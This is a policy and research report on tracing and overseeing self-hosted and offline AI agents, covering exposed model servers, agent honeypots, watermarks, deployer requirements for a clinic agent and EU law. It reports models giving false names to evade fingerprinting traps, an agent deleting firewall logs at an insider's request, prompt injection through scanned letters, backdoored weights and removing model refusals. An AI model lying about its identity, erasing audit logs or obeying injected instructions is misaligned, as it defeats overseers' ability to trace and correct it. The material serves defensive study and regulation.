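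Some owners expose their models by accident. Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, accepts requests only from its own machine unless the owner changes a setting. Many owners change it so they can reach the model from another device but do not add a password, so anyone on the internet can use the model. Researchers can find these servers by scanning internet addresses.

The totals depend heavily on the method. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) reports a one-day scan in September 2025 that found Ollama on 21,100 machines. More than half were in one part of Amazon's network, and many of those ran dozens of unrelated services, which suggests that they were decoys for attackers. Removing machines with more than 45 services left 10,600. The researchers sent two harmless questions to each remaining machine, and only about 1,500 answered either one. Cisco used a different search engine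 that month and counted only 1,139 servers. insecurestack's *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* (2026) reports about 25,000, counted with Cisco's method in April 2026.

Longer scans produce much higher counts. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with Censys, recorded 175,108 Ollama machines in 130 countries over 293 days. But 36% of them appeared only once, and a core of 23,000 accounted for most of the activity. A home connection's internet address can also change, so one machine may be counted several times. *Exploring and Exploiting Security Vulnerabilities in Self-Hosted LLM Services* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) covered 16 kinds of model software and found 71,249 services. Three-quarters of those that responded accepted requests without a password.

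These surveys are more useful for finding careless owners than hostile ones, because a criminal who leaves Ollama at its default setting does not appear in them. SentinelLABS found that 48% of the machines advertised the ability to call tools, so a stranger might be able to do more than generate text on them. At least 201 used standard instructions telling the model to ignore its safeguards. The researchers could not establish what kind of network 16% to 19% of the machines were on, depending on the classification, so the owners of those machines are hard to warn.

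An open server can occasionally give investigators an unusually full view of an attacker. *LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) describes a June 2026 case in which someone used a stranger's open Ollama server to run an automated hacking tool. The tool sent its complete instructions with every request, so researchers at the security firm Sysdig, who could observe the server, were able to read each stage of the plan. All the targets were practice systems, and the person's intentions remain unclear. A month earlier, Sysdig had followed a real intrusion in which the model ran elsewhere, and the researchers saw the agent's actions but none of its instructions.

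### Agents that visit websites and traps

A website can record everything an agent does there, but the agent may not identify itself as an agent. HUMAN Security's *2026 State of AI Traffic and Cyberthreat Benchmark* (2026) attributes about 69% of the AI traffic it observed in 2025 to OpenAI. A private agent that controls an ordinary browser from a home connection could easily be missing from such figures. Agents' names are also easy to fake. In February 2026, DataDome (2026) recorded 16.4 million requests falsely labeled as coming from one of Meta's agents. HUMAN Security and DataDome both sell protection against bots.

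Researchers can look for hostile agents by setting traps. Reworr and Volkov (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, put deliberately vulnerable servers online and hid instructions in the servers' responses. An ordinary attack program ignores these instructions, while an agent may follow them. They also timed the replies to distinguish agents from people, who take longer than a model to read and follow an instruction.

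By December 2025, the dashboard of Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* showed 16.6 million attempts to interact with the trap. Only 14 had passed the first test, and 3 had passed both. Both counts are minimums, because they exclude any agent that ignored the hidden instructions. The trap also imitated only a remote login service. Hacking agents have improved so much since then that a low count from 2025 is weak evidence of how common they are now.

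A newer design tries to identify the attacker's model and agent program. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built fake services that withhold something the attacker wants until the agent reveals information about itself. One service asks which model is connecting, then requests short pieces of writing, such as a risk assessment, which a classifier compares with samples from known models. Another delays a reply for 150 seconds to see how the agent program handles the wait.

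In tests with 15 models, the traps identified the right model in 90% to 92% of attacks on two services, mostly because the agents gave their model's name. Writing style alone identified the model correctly about half the time. In a separate test with four agent programs, the traps identified the right program in 92% of runs.

The researchers then told six models to give a false name, which the models did in 92% of runs. The combined method, which accepted any plausible name, was right in only 8% of runs. Classifying by writing style alone was still right in 77%, although the classifier had trained on the same trap and tasks. Pasquini and colleagues suggest accepting a name only if they have writing samples from that model, which raised the combined method's accuracy to 79%. But every false name in the test belonged to a model for which they had no samples. An attacker could get around the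 fix by naming a model for which they do.

The team also tried the older approach of hiding an instruction for the agent to identify itself. In 30 runs with five models, every agent recognised the trick and none gave its real model name. Some then warned their operator that the server was a trap.

Correctly identifying the software doesn't reveal who is using it, since the same open-weight model may run on a laptop, a rented server or a stranger's unsecured machine. The traps can still help track which models attackers use, which would help developers and governments judge the effect of a release. A small early deployment has recorded real attacks, including one by an agent running DeepSeek-V4.1, but too few to estimate how common they are.

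### Malware and the victim's evidence

Malware that contacts a hosted model gives the provider a chance to intervene. Google disabled the assets behind PROMPTFLUX, a malicious program that requested new code from Gemini to help it avoid antivirus software. No provider can do this when the model runs on the attacker's hardware.

Investigators have so far found few examples of misuse involving locally run models. Fishbein's *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* lists five families of malware that use a language model while running. Two contain keys to commercial services, one uses a free online service, and one uses whatever AI tool the victim has installed. Only the ransomware PromptLock calls a locally run model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. It was a prototype from New York University, and the security firm ESET had not seen it in any real attack, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

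Accounts differ on what traffic PromptLock would produce. Fishbein describes the model as running on the infected computer, with no outgoing calls. But ESET told The Hacker News (2025) that the attacker could connect the victim's network to a server running the model elsewhere. Using a remote server avoids copying a file of several gigabytes to the victim's machine, but it creates a connection that the victim's network staff could notice. Running the model locally would leave the large file on the machine and put a sudden load on its processor.

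A sample of five malware families is too small to show how often criminals use local models. Researchers mostly see malware that someone has submitted for analysis, and ordinary malware written with a private agent contains no model for them to find. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) warns that AI assistance is often invisible in the records of an attack. In one case, the firm could prove that an attacker had used AI only because the attacker had left the development tools on a device that Sophos could examine. In July 2026, Palo Alto Networks was able to identify the use of a DeepSeek model because an attacker had accidentally exposed logs showing it.

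### Identifying a model from its weights or its writing

If investigators obtain the model itself, for example from a seized computer, they can try to trace where it came from. Casper and colleagues review several ways to do this.

A developer can put a watermark in the weights before release. One way is to train the model to give an unusual response to a secret input, so an investigator can test for the watermark by sending that input. Another is to add a faint pattern to the parameters, which an investigator can detect only with the model file. Every downloaded copy normally contains the same watermark, so the watermark identifies the model but not the downloader. A hub could put a different watermark in each copy, but it would then need to know who received which one.

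To watermark text, the software running the model slightly favours certain words according to a secret rule. Suppose the rule favours half the vocabulary, and the favoured half changes with each word the model writes. In 200 words of ordinary text, about 100 will be favoured words, give or take 7. If a text has 140, it almost certainly carries the watermark. This can work on a hosted service, where the provider controls the software, but someone running the model on their own hardware can leave the watermarking out.

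Developers have tried to build text watermarks into the weights so that the owner cannot switch them off. However, Casper and colleagues cite tests in which these watermarks became undetectable after ordinary changes, including quantisation and fine-tuning, which many owners make for innocent reasons. Marks in the parameters themselves, rather than in the text, can be more durable, but a new model trained on the old one's answers can still lack them.

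Researchers can test whether one model was derived from another without relying on a watermark. Separately trained models start from different random weights, and their weights remain largely unrelated after training. Fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly, so an altered copy still resembles its parent. A statistical test can determine whether the resemblance is too strong to be chance. By repeating the comparison over many models, researchers can work out which models came from which.

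Comparing one pair is cheap, but the number of pairs grows quickly:

pairs = models × (models − 1) ÷ 2

Comparing every pair of the 12,182 models in the 10a Labs count, leaving out the datasets, would take about 74 million tests. Comparing each model with only 50 well-known originals would take about 609,000, but would not show how the altered copies relate to one another. Current methods also have difficulty with models blended from several parents and with people who disguise a model's origin.

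A family tree of models could help a hub find unlabelled copies of a banned model, or help a developer learn which releases criminals prefer. It would help the victim of a fraudulent email less, because they have only a few hundred words of text and no model to examine.

### Identifiers for agents

Agents would be easier to trace if they identified themselves. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes three measures. An agent identifier would let a website or another party know that it is dealing with an agent, and could include details such as who is responsible for the agent. Activity logs would record what the agent did, and real-time monitoring would flag problems while it was still working.

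A company that hosts an agent can do all this itself. When people run agents themselves, the paper suggests relying on other businesses, including providers of computing power and of the tools and services the agents use. A bank, for instance, could let agents make payments only if they present a valid identifier, and keep its own log of each request.

This would work well for honest owners. If someone's invoice agent began sending hundreds of requests an hour, the bank could contact the owner instead of blocking the account. A digital signature could also stop an agent from impersonating another agent, and the false Meta traffic shows that this is a real problem. But a hostile owner's agent can leave out the identifier and pretend to be a person. The bank would then need to recognise agents from their behaviour, or check that every customer is human.

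Neither check works on an agent that stays offline. Suppose a fraudster has a stolen customer list and asks an offline agent to write each customer a convincing letter about an unpaid bill. The hub recorded the download of a popular model weeks ago, along with many thousands of other downloads. The fraudster rents no hardware, the agent contacts no website that could require an identifier, and any logs are on the fraudster's own disk.

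The first outside signal comes when the fraudster's letters arrive. A recipient may report one, and the police can trace the bank account it names. They can do this without knowing that a model wrote the letter, which they probably could not tell from the text. If the fraudster asked the agent only for advice and never used the output, there would be no outside signal.

### What wider observation would cost

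Outside observers could see more by collecting more data, but most of the people they watched would be innocent. If criminals made 100 of GLM-5.3-Flash's 441,000 first-week downloads, an investigator would face about 4,400 harmless downloads for each criminal one. If a hub required identification, it could keep a list of everyone who downloaded the model from it, including journalists and researchers with good reasons for privacy, while a criminal could stay off the list by getting a copy from someone else.

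Identifiers carry a similar risk. If an agent showed the same identifier to every website, companies could combine their records and learn what its owner buys, reads and worries about. Using a different identifier for each site would reduce this risk if only a court or another independent body could link them. Chan and colleagues also discuss the danger that such measures would concentrate power in the companies that run them.

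Monitoring internet connections seems to offer the worst trade-off between detection and privacy. It would affect every household, yet encryption would hide most of what mattered and an offline agent would produce no traffic. Traps such as decoy servers intrude far less on privacy, because few people without hostile intentions try to break into them. Scanning for open model servers is also reasonable if researchers warn the owners and do not read their data.

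Services can also intervene where harm would occur, without identifying an agent. A bank that delays an unusual payment protects its customer whether the request came from a person, a hosted model or an agent on somebody's laptop.

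## Setting requirements for organisations that run offline agents

An organisation that runs an offline agent is easier to oversee than a fraudster running the same model on a laptop. The organisation has an address that an inspector can visit, and usually a licence or contracts that it could lose. A regulator can therefore require it to run a guard, limit the agent's reach and keep a log. The difficulty is choosing requirements that the organisation can meet and the inspector can check.

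### A test for a reasonable requirement

A requirement for an offline deployer is reasonable if it meets three conditions:

- The deployer controls the thing required.
- The deployer's hardware can bear it.
- An inspector can check it without a live connection to the machine.

A deployer cannot promise that a downloaded model will never follow a malicious instruction, because someone else trained it. Nor can the deployer run a 20-billion-parameter guard beside a 30-billion-parameter agent on a 24 GB card. Sending a regulator every action in real time would require connecting the machine to an external network, which may defeat the purpose of running the agent offline.

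Most subjects of regulation can pass or fail this test, depending on the wording.

| Subject | A requirement that fails | A requirement that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Guard | Block every harmful action: no deployer controls a guard's mistakes | Run a guard that fits the machine, and test it on the deployer's own tasks |
| Network limits | Prove that no data has ever left: nobody can check this afterwards | Block every destination that is not on a written list |
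| Logs | Send each action to the regulator live: this needs a connection | Record every tool call where the agent cannot change the record |
| Human approval | Never approve a mistake: no deployer can ensure this | Have a named person approve listed actions after seeing the exact change |
| Version control | Always run the newest model: it may not fit the hardware | Record which versions ran, and keep a tested one to go back to |
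| Incident reports | Report within an hour of the event: the deployer may not know of it yet | Report within a day of discovery, and review logs on a fixed schedule |
| Staff training | Guarantee that all staff understand AI: no deployer controls this | Train the people who use the agent, and have them show that they can stop it |

The test only rules out requirements that cannot work. A requirement that passes may still impose a burden greater than its benefits, so a regulator also needs to know how large that burden is and which failures the requirement would miss.

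### A clinic with a records agent

Suppose a clinic with 12 staff runs an agent on a workstation that has no internet access and connects only to the server holding the patient records. The agent reads scanned letters from hospitals, proposes changes to the records and drafts referrals. The workstation has a 48 GB graphics card, which has enough memory for Qwen 3.8 27B at 4 bits and an 8-billion-parameter guard model. The agent handles 60 letters a day and takes about ten actions on each, one of which changes a record.

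Being offline does not protect the clinic from prompt injection, because a scanned letter can contain a hidden instruction. The table lists what an inspector could ask for. Its costs are rough estimates based on the speeds and sizes in earlier sections.

| Requirement | Evidence for the inspector | Cost to the clinic | Failure it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard | The guard's version and settings, and its results on dummy letters during the visit | At least 4 GB of graphics memory and about 4 minutes of checking a day | A wrong dose that looks like an ordinary update |
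| Network limit | The list of permitted addresses, and a failed attempt to load a web page from the agent's account | A few hours to set up, then carrying files by hand | Data that leaves on a USB drive or through the records server |
| Logs | One action of the inspector's choice, traced from the letter to the record and compared with the server's own log | Under 0.5 GB for six months | A file the agent opened on the workstation without logging it |
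| Human approval | The approvers' names, the actions they must approve and the time they took over each | About 30 minutes a day | An approver who waits ten seconds and then clicks "yes" |
| Version control | Hashes of the model, guard, agent program and rules, recalculated with the inspector's own software | About an hour per change, and roughly 20 GB of disk space per old version | A second agent on another computer |
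| Incident reports | The incident book, compared with corrections that staff made to patient records | About an hour per incident | Errors that nobody noticed |
| Staff training | A member of staff stops the agent and finds a logged action while the inspector watches | Two hours a year per person | Shortcuts that staff take on ordinary days |

Much of this evidence comes from observing how things work in practice, because documents alone can mislead. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that firms often offer an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. An inspector needs to know who the reviewer is, what they may decide, what triggers an intervention and what happened the last time the system behaved abnormally. IAPP also finds that mid-sized companies usually have a record-keeping policy but often cannot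 show that it covers the AI system.

The inspector should test with dummy patients, so that no real record is changed, and should look at as few real entries as possible. If the regulator copied the whole log, it would have to protect a second set of the clinic's medical data.

### Bringing updates to an isolated machine

Someone has to carry each guard update to the clinic's workstation, and the machine has to check that the file is genuine without contacting the supplier. To make this possible, the supplier uses a private key to add a digital signature to the file. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the supplier signed the file and that nobody has changed it since.

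1. When the clinic first installs the guard, it gets the supplier's public key by a separate route, such as a printed copy with the contract.
2. A staff member downloads each update on another computer, scans it for malware and copies it to a USB drive kept for this purpose.
3. The workstation checks the signature and refuses any version older than the one installed. Otherwise, someone could bring back an old guard with a known weakness, whose signature is still valid.
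4. The clinic runs the old and new guards on the same dummy letters and compares their detection and false alarm rates.
5. If the new guard does well, the clinic installs it, logs its hash and keeps the old one in case of trouble.

This might take an hour a month. A monthly schedule leaves the guard up to a month behind new attacks, so the supplier needs a way to tell the clinic about urgent updates, such as a phone call. The signature does not show that the guard works well, and anyone who stole the supplier's private key could sign a harmful update. The USB drive also gives attackers a way into a machine that otherwise has few.

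A downloaded model needs similar checks. The clinic can compare the file's hash with the one its developer published. However, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, joint guidance from New Zealand's cyber security centre (NCSC-NZ) and agencies in seven other countries, notes in its advice on data that such a check detects only changes made after publication. If the developer's own copy was already harmful, the hashes will match.

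Many clinics would download a copy quantised by a volunteer, and its hash cannot match the developer's. It is safer to download the original, check its hash and quantise it in-house, or to pay a trusted IT supplier to do this.

Some model file formats can contain code that runs when a user loads the model. NCSC-NZ cites 2025 research which found that people were still uploading malicious files of this kind to popular sharing sites without security checks flagging them. The agencies recommend formats that hold only weights, but these do not protect against a backdoor in the weights themselves. A model with such a backdoor behaves normally until it meets a hidden trigger. Testing on dummy letters is unlikely to include the trigger, so the clinic still has to limit what the agent can do.

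### Reviewing logs on a schedule

The clinic's log may go unread unless someone sets aside time for it. At 600 actions a day, the agent takes 3,000 in a five-day week. A guard with a 2% false alarm rate would flag about 60 harmless ones. Reading those at a minute each would take an hour.

The reviewer also needs to look at some actions the guard did not flag, since those include its misses. Checking a random sample gives a known chance of finding a recurring error:

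chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − share of actions that are wrong)^(number checked)

If 1% of the unflagged actions are wrong, a sample of 50 has a 39% chance of including at least one of them. Over four weekly samples, the chance rises to 87%. The reviewer must compare each action with the original letter, because a wrong dose looks normal in the log.

The time between reviews determines how much damage can build up. An obvious fault that starts just after a weekly review could affect 300 letters before the next one, compared with 60 if someone reviews the log daily. A subtler fault could last for a month or more, so the clinic should keep backups going back at least that far. Restoring an old backup would also erase a month of correct changes, but staff can use the log to reverse just the agent's mistakes.

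At each review, the clinic can also use another computer to email the log's latest hash to an outside accountant, to protect the log against later tampering.

### Stopping an agent that no outside party can reach

If a developer or regulator discovers a dangerous fault in an agent that a clinic runs offline, they can only ask the clinic to switch it off. The clinic therefore needs a phone number that someone answers and a person on duty who knows what to do.

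That person should first withdraw the agent's access at the records server. This prevents further changes to records even if the workstation has frozen or the agent program doesn't respond to its stop button. They should then stop the agent program and unplug the network cable. Before restarting anything, staff should copy the log and check which changes the agent left half finished. An inspector can then use the server's own log to confirm that no requests arrived after the stop.

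Nights and weekends are harder, and the simplest solution is for the agent to run only when a trained person is in the building. Its access to the server could expire every evening and have to be renewed by someone each morning. If a clinic forgot about the agent, it would then stay off instead of working unsupervised.

To test whether a clinic can stop its offline agent, an inspector can phone during opening hours and ask staff to do so. The call takes a few minutes and needs no connection to the computer running the agent. Stopping the agent does not undo its earlier mistakes. It also depends on the clinic's cooperation, since the clinic could ignore the request, claim to have complied and later produce a false log.

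### What EU law asks of deployers

The EU's AI Act already requires some of this for systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties in full. The main ones are:

- Human oversight: the deployer must assign it to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.
- Monitoring: the deployer must follow the system's instructions for use. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the authority and the provider or distributor.
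- Incidents: the deployer must report a serious incident immediately, first to the provider and then to any importer or distributor and the authorities.
- Logs: the deployer must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, to the extent that it controls them, unless other law provides otherwise.
- Notice: an employer must tell affected workers and their representatives before using the system at work.

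These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, they now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for systems covered by the product laws in Annex I. The National Law Review gives employment, education and credit assessment as examples of Annex III uses, and medical devices as an example of Annex I systems.

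The clinic's agent is probably not high-risk if it only files letters and drafts referrals. It would fall under Annex III if it ranked emergency patients by urgency, and it could fall under Annex I if it were built into a medical device. The clinic's duties can therefore differ greatly depending on what the agent does, even with the same model and workstation.

Running an agent offline makes some of the duties heavier. A provider that hosts the system may hold many of the logs, but when the agent runs on the clinic's workstation, the clinic controls all of them and must keep them. A clinic that downloaded its software from a volunteer may also have no provider to notify. The German engineering association VDE explains that the clinic then reports directly to the authority.

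A clinic that assembles its own agent may become its provider, because the Act's definition includes an organisation that develops an AI system and puts it into service under its own name. If the system is high-risk, the clinic takes on a second, longer set of duties and must write the instructions for use that it then has to follow. A small organisation may therefore be better off buying a finished offline product from a company that accepts the provider's role.

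Deployers of any AI system, high-risk or not, must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. KI-Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) explains that July's amendment kept this duty but clarified that employers need not guarantee that each person reaches a particular level. This fits the test above, since an employer controls the training it offers but not how much each person learns.

### Official guidance for organisations that host their own agents

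Security agencies have published advice on self-hosted models and on agents, but little on the two together. The closest match for the clinic's hardware is *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), by the US National Security Agency and other American and allied agencies. It is mainly for organisations that run somebody else's AI system on their own premises or in a private cloud.

The agencies recommend inspecting a downloaded model in a separate secure area before using it, keeping hashes of each version, storing logs where nobody can alter them, and repeating all the tests after every model update. They also recommend guarding the weights against theft. That advice matters less for a model anyone can download, unless the clinic has trained its copy on patient records, which an attacker might be able to extract. The document does not discuss agents, so the clinic cannot use it to decide which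 tool calls need approval.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly with cyber security agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, recommends that the system's designers or operators, never the agent, decide which actions need approval. It also recommends that agents have no permission to write to logs and that a person review any request to delete them. In one of its examples, an insider asks a patching agent to install an update and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes the evidence because its permissions allow it.

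This guidance has no separate advice for self-hosted or offline agents. Most of it still applies, but live monitoring requires someone at the clinic to watch the agent. The agencies' recommendation to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" is more awkward, because medical records are sensitive and a clinic that followed it strictly would not run the agent. The recommendation is not binding, and it may be right for an agent that can change records unsupervised. But it offers little to organisations that chose an offline model because their data is sensitive.

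The American standards agency NIST is still writing most of its guidance on agents. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* describes its project to adapt the US government's standard catalogue of security controls, with one set planned for single agents and another for groups of agents. By late October 2026, NIST had released only an outline for predictive AI from this project. (Under a September executive order, US agencies now write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so the title does not refer only to unusually powerful systems.) NIST is also publishing a series on how agents should identify themselves and obtain permissions, which includes *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). In November, it announced a draft catalogue of attacks on agents, which is open for comment until 18 December (NIST, 2026).

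Organisations can already use NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), written with the NSA and the US cyber security agency CISA. It recommends limiting network access to a list of approved destinations, building a way to shut an agent down quickly and practising for incidents. The practices are voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though the agencies note that the practices may also apply to deployers. None of the practices is specific to self-hosted models.

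The document defines a control incident as a significant action that breaks the operator's limits and that nobody instructed the agent to take. An action caused by a hidden instruction in a letter does not count, because an attacker gave the instruction. This distinction is useful to researchers, but a clinic may not know the cause for weeks, so its incident form should record what the agent did and allow the cause to be added later. The form should also cover near misses, which NIST defines separately, such as a wrong dose that a nurse caught before approving it.

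None of these documents is specific to health care or finance. A bank can meet the EU AI Act's monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules of financial services law, and it keeps its AI logs with the records that law already requires. Article 26 has no equivalent provision for clinics, which must combine the general security advice with their own regulator's rules on patient records.

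### The burden on small deployers

The strongest objection to such requirements is that they most burden people who are trying to protect others' data. A small clinic or law firm that keeps its files on its own machine has removed the risk that a provider will read or lose them. If compliance costs too much, the clinic or firm may send the files to a hosted service or run the agent without telling anyone.

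Staff at the clinic spend about 2.5 hours a week on approvals and just under 2 hours reviewing logs. Training and updates add about 36 hours a year, or 45 minutes a week, which brings oversight to about 5 hours a week. If the agent saves five minutes on each of 300 letters a week, it saves the clinic 25 hours.

Suppose that another clinic with the same number of staff handles only 30 letters a week. Its staff would spend only about 20 minutes a week on approvals and alarms, but the random sample, the training and the updates would take as long as before. Oversight would then take up nearly 2 of the 2.5 hours that the agent saves each week. This clinic would have little reason to use an agent, or to be honest about its oversight if it did.

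Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that Article 26 of the amended EU AI Act has no exemption for small deployers, although the Act promises support for smaller firms. A blanket exemption would be a mistake, because a wrong dose harms a patient as much in a small clinic as in a large one. Scaling the duties to what the agent can do makes more sense.

| What the agent can do | Suitable duties |
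|---|---|
| Read files and draft text for a person to check | Network limit, record of versions, basic training |
| Change records that the deployer can restore | The duties above, plus a guard, logs, scheduled reviews and backups |
| Take actions that the deployer cannot reverse, such as sending records to an outsider | The duties above, plus approval of each such action, a second independent log and practice in stopping the agent |

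A deployer could then reduce its duties by reducing the agent's permissions. If the smaller clinic let the agent only draft changes for staff to enter, it could drop the log reviews and the guard. The agent would save less time, but an inspector could confirm the arrangement in minutes by checking that the agent's account cannot write to the records server.

Permissions measure only part of an agent's risk, however. An agent that can only read patient records may leave a penicillin allergy out of a summary, and a doctor who relies on the summary may prescribe penicillin. The AI Act avoids this gap by basing risk on a system's purpose, but it treats an agent that can only suggest a decision much like one that can carry it out. A regulator could consider both permissions and purpose, and require regular accuracy checks wherever people rely on an agent's output for serious decisions, even if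 the agent has read-only access.

Small deployers can also share the fixed costs. One IT supplier could test each guard update and model on dummy letters, sign the approved files and send them to a hundred clinics, without seeing any patient records. Sokhansanj proposes a further incentive, a legal safe harbour that would limit the liability of people who use local AI responsibly. The clinic could then have some protection from a lawsuit if it had kept its logs, reviewed them on time and reported any errors it found. The protection should depend on evidence of that work, because requiring only a written policy would reward the paperwork that IAPP warns about.

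## Setting legal duties for developers, distributors and private users

A legal duty works only if it binds someone who still controls something useful: the developer before release, a model hub while it hosts the file, or a person whom a court can identify after harm occurs. An inspector can visit a clinic that runs an agent, but the company that developed the model may be in another country, and the volunteer who compressed it may have given only a username. Nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded.

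| Stage | Duty | What an authority can enforce | What it cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | Tampering tests | The developer runs them and hands over the results | Resistance to methods that people invent later |
| Before release | Data filtering | The developer records what it removed, and an auditor samples the training data | Ignorance of material that an owner supplies later |
| Before release | Staged access | The weights stay private until an agreed date or result | Anything after the weights are out |
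| Distribution | Hub rules | The hub labels altered models and checks who uploads them | Sharing through other sites or private disks |
| Distribution | Takedown | One site removes the file | Recall of downloaded copies |
| After release | Incident reports | Developers and deployers pass on what they learn | Reports of harm that nobody noticed |
| After release | Liability | An identifiable company pays compensation | Payment from an anonymous uploader |
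| After release | Criminal law | Courts punish offenders whom the police can find | Detection of a crime that leaves no trail |

### Before the weights are public

A regulator has the most power before release, when one company still holds every copy of the model. It could require that company to test how easily someone can remove the model's safeguards. It could not sensibly require the safeguards to withstand tampering, because no model tested in TamperBench did so, and such a rule would amount to a ban on open release. A more workable rule would require the developer to remove the model's refusals itself, then measure and report what the altered model can do, because that is the version a criminal would use.

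A duty to filter training data has to apply much earlier, because a developer cannot filter the data after training the model on it. This matters for models built in stages. According to Z.ai's model card, GLM-5.3 uses the same base as GLM-5.2, and every improvement came from later training. A filtering rule introduced in the summer of 2026 would have come too late for that base. Such a rule would also suit biology better than hacking.

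Casper and colleagues recommend staged access, which gives selected users the model before the public can download it. This is the easiest of these duties to enforce, because anyone can see whether the weights are on a hub. But a waiting period only helps if someone uses it to find problems and the developer is prepared to act on them.

### GLM-5.3's two-week delay

Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 is the best-documented case of an open release staged for safety reasons. When the company announced the model on 14 August 2026, it promised to publish the weights in about two weeks, after it had finished security assessments and strengthened the safeguards. Baptista and Chen reported that a small group of launch partners would get access first. Z.ai also said that only verified users could use the most sensitive hacking functions, through a "trusted access" programme.

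Z.ai released the weights on Hugging Face on 28 August, on schedule, two weeks after the announcement. In the model card, it reported that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" and listed benchmark scores, but did not give the results of the extra evaluation or say what it had changed. Cornelißen concluded the next day that outsiders could not judge what the two weeks had achieved.

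The trusted-access promise could apply only to Z.ai's own service. The company acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the public weights, Axios reported on the day of the announcement. Nine days after the release, the model card showed 410,074 downloads in the past month and 37 quantised versions.

Government testers published their findings too late to influence the decision. CAISI's assessment came out on 17 September. Japan's AI Safety Institute followed on 30 October, finding that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Either report could have been useful to Z.ai in August, but by the time they appeared, they could only help defenders know what to expect.

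The delay also left a gap, because Z.ai released the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash a day before the main model, and people had already been using it under the name Ox Alpha (TechNode, *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights*, 2026). In a later test by Anthropic, the smaller model turned a known Chrome flaw into a working attack with 20 minutes of human attention. Vonk put the price of that run at $20.40. A staged release that covers only the flagship may leave much of the same ability available in a smaller model.

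The delay gave the launch partners two weeks to look for flaws in their own software. CAISI put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the best American models at hacking, so the delay lengthened the defenders' lead by roughly an eighth. The precedent, apparently the first of its kind in China, may matter more than this small benefit.

A law based on the same idea would need firmer terms. It would require the developer to give independent testers the weights during the waiting period, state in advance which results would make it postpone the release, and publish a summary of the findings. Without those terms, a company could release the model on schedule whatever the tests show.

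### Hubs, licences and takedowns

Once a model's weights are public, a regulator can still give orders to the hub that hosts them, but those orders may achieve less than expected. Sokhansanj describes how Hugging Face removed a model that someone had fine-tuned on a notoriously hateful section of the 4chan forum. Hugging Face said only that the model broke its terms of service, and people could still download it elsewhere.

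European law already requires hosting services to accept and process reports of illegal content. But a model that never refuses requests is not illegal in itself in most places, so a hub can usually leave it up. Legislators can change this for narrow categories. The UK's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, contained an offence of possessing, making or distributing an AI tool designed to create images of child sexual abuse. A category this specific gives the hub something definite to look for and threatens few legitimate researchers.

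For other altered models, the most useful rule for hubs is probably an identity check on the few accounts that supply about half of the compressed copies. This would affect far fewer people than checking every downloader, although suppliers who refused could move to another site.

Developers can also attach conditions through a licence. GLM-5.3's licence allows people to use, modify and sell the model, with one exception. According to Cornelißen, a business must first pass a security review if it offers the model as a service to others and its group has revenue above $10 billion in twelve months. Z.ai decides what the review covers. The clause might influence a few of the world's largest cloud companies, which employ lawyers and have assets to protect, but it has no effect on a criminal group with a rented server.

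Sokhansanj doubts that even broader licence conditions would hold up in court. Copyright usually protects human authorship, so a judge may find that nobody holds copyright in a set of weights. Companies normally enforce their terms by cutting off a customer's access, which is impossible when the customer already has the file. One proposal would give a single trusted body the right to sue on behalf of many developers, but that body would still have to identify someone to sue.

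### After release: reports, damages and prosecution

Open-weight developers depend on others to tell them about incidents, so requiring developers to pass on reports would achieve little unless victims, deployers and security firms knew where to send them. A public reporting office could help, particularly if it accepted reports before anyone knew which model was involved.

If an altered model helps someone break into a hospital, those who might be held liable include the original developer, the person who altered the model, the hub and the attacker. The attacker is the most to blame but often the hardest to find. The European Commission proposed a directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in early 2025, as Sokhansanj recounts, without settling how to divide responsibility.

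The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. It excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control counts as the manufacturer of the modified version. Courts have yet to decide whether a model is defective because a third party could remove its refusals, or whether releasing free weights to promote a paid service counts as commercial activity.

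Sokhansanj's proposed safe harbour would protect developers as well as users. To qualify, a developer would have to make its model resist common jailbreaks, document what the model can do and identify foreseeable risks. The proposal builds on an earlier one for models with limited capacity for harm, and the protection makes most sense for those models. If it also covered models capable of advanced hacking, a company could publish one, complete the paperwork and leave victims to bear the loss. Critics of similar protection for companies that suffer data breaches, in US states such as Ohio, say it simply gives powerful firms immunity.

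Criminal law needs the fewest changes, because fraud and hacking are crimes whatever tool the offender used. It can also apply to some suppliers. Britain's Computer Misuse Act makes it an offence to supply a program or data in the belief that someone is likely to use it for hacking. Model weights seem to count as a program or data. A prosecutor would still have to prove what the uploader believed, which is easier when the uploader advertises a model for breaking into networks than when they promise fewer refusals.

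### How the EU AI Act treats open models

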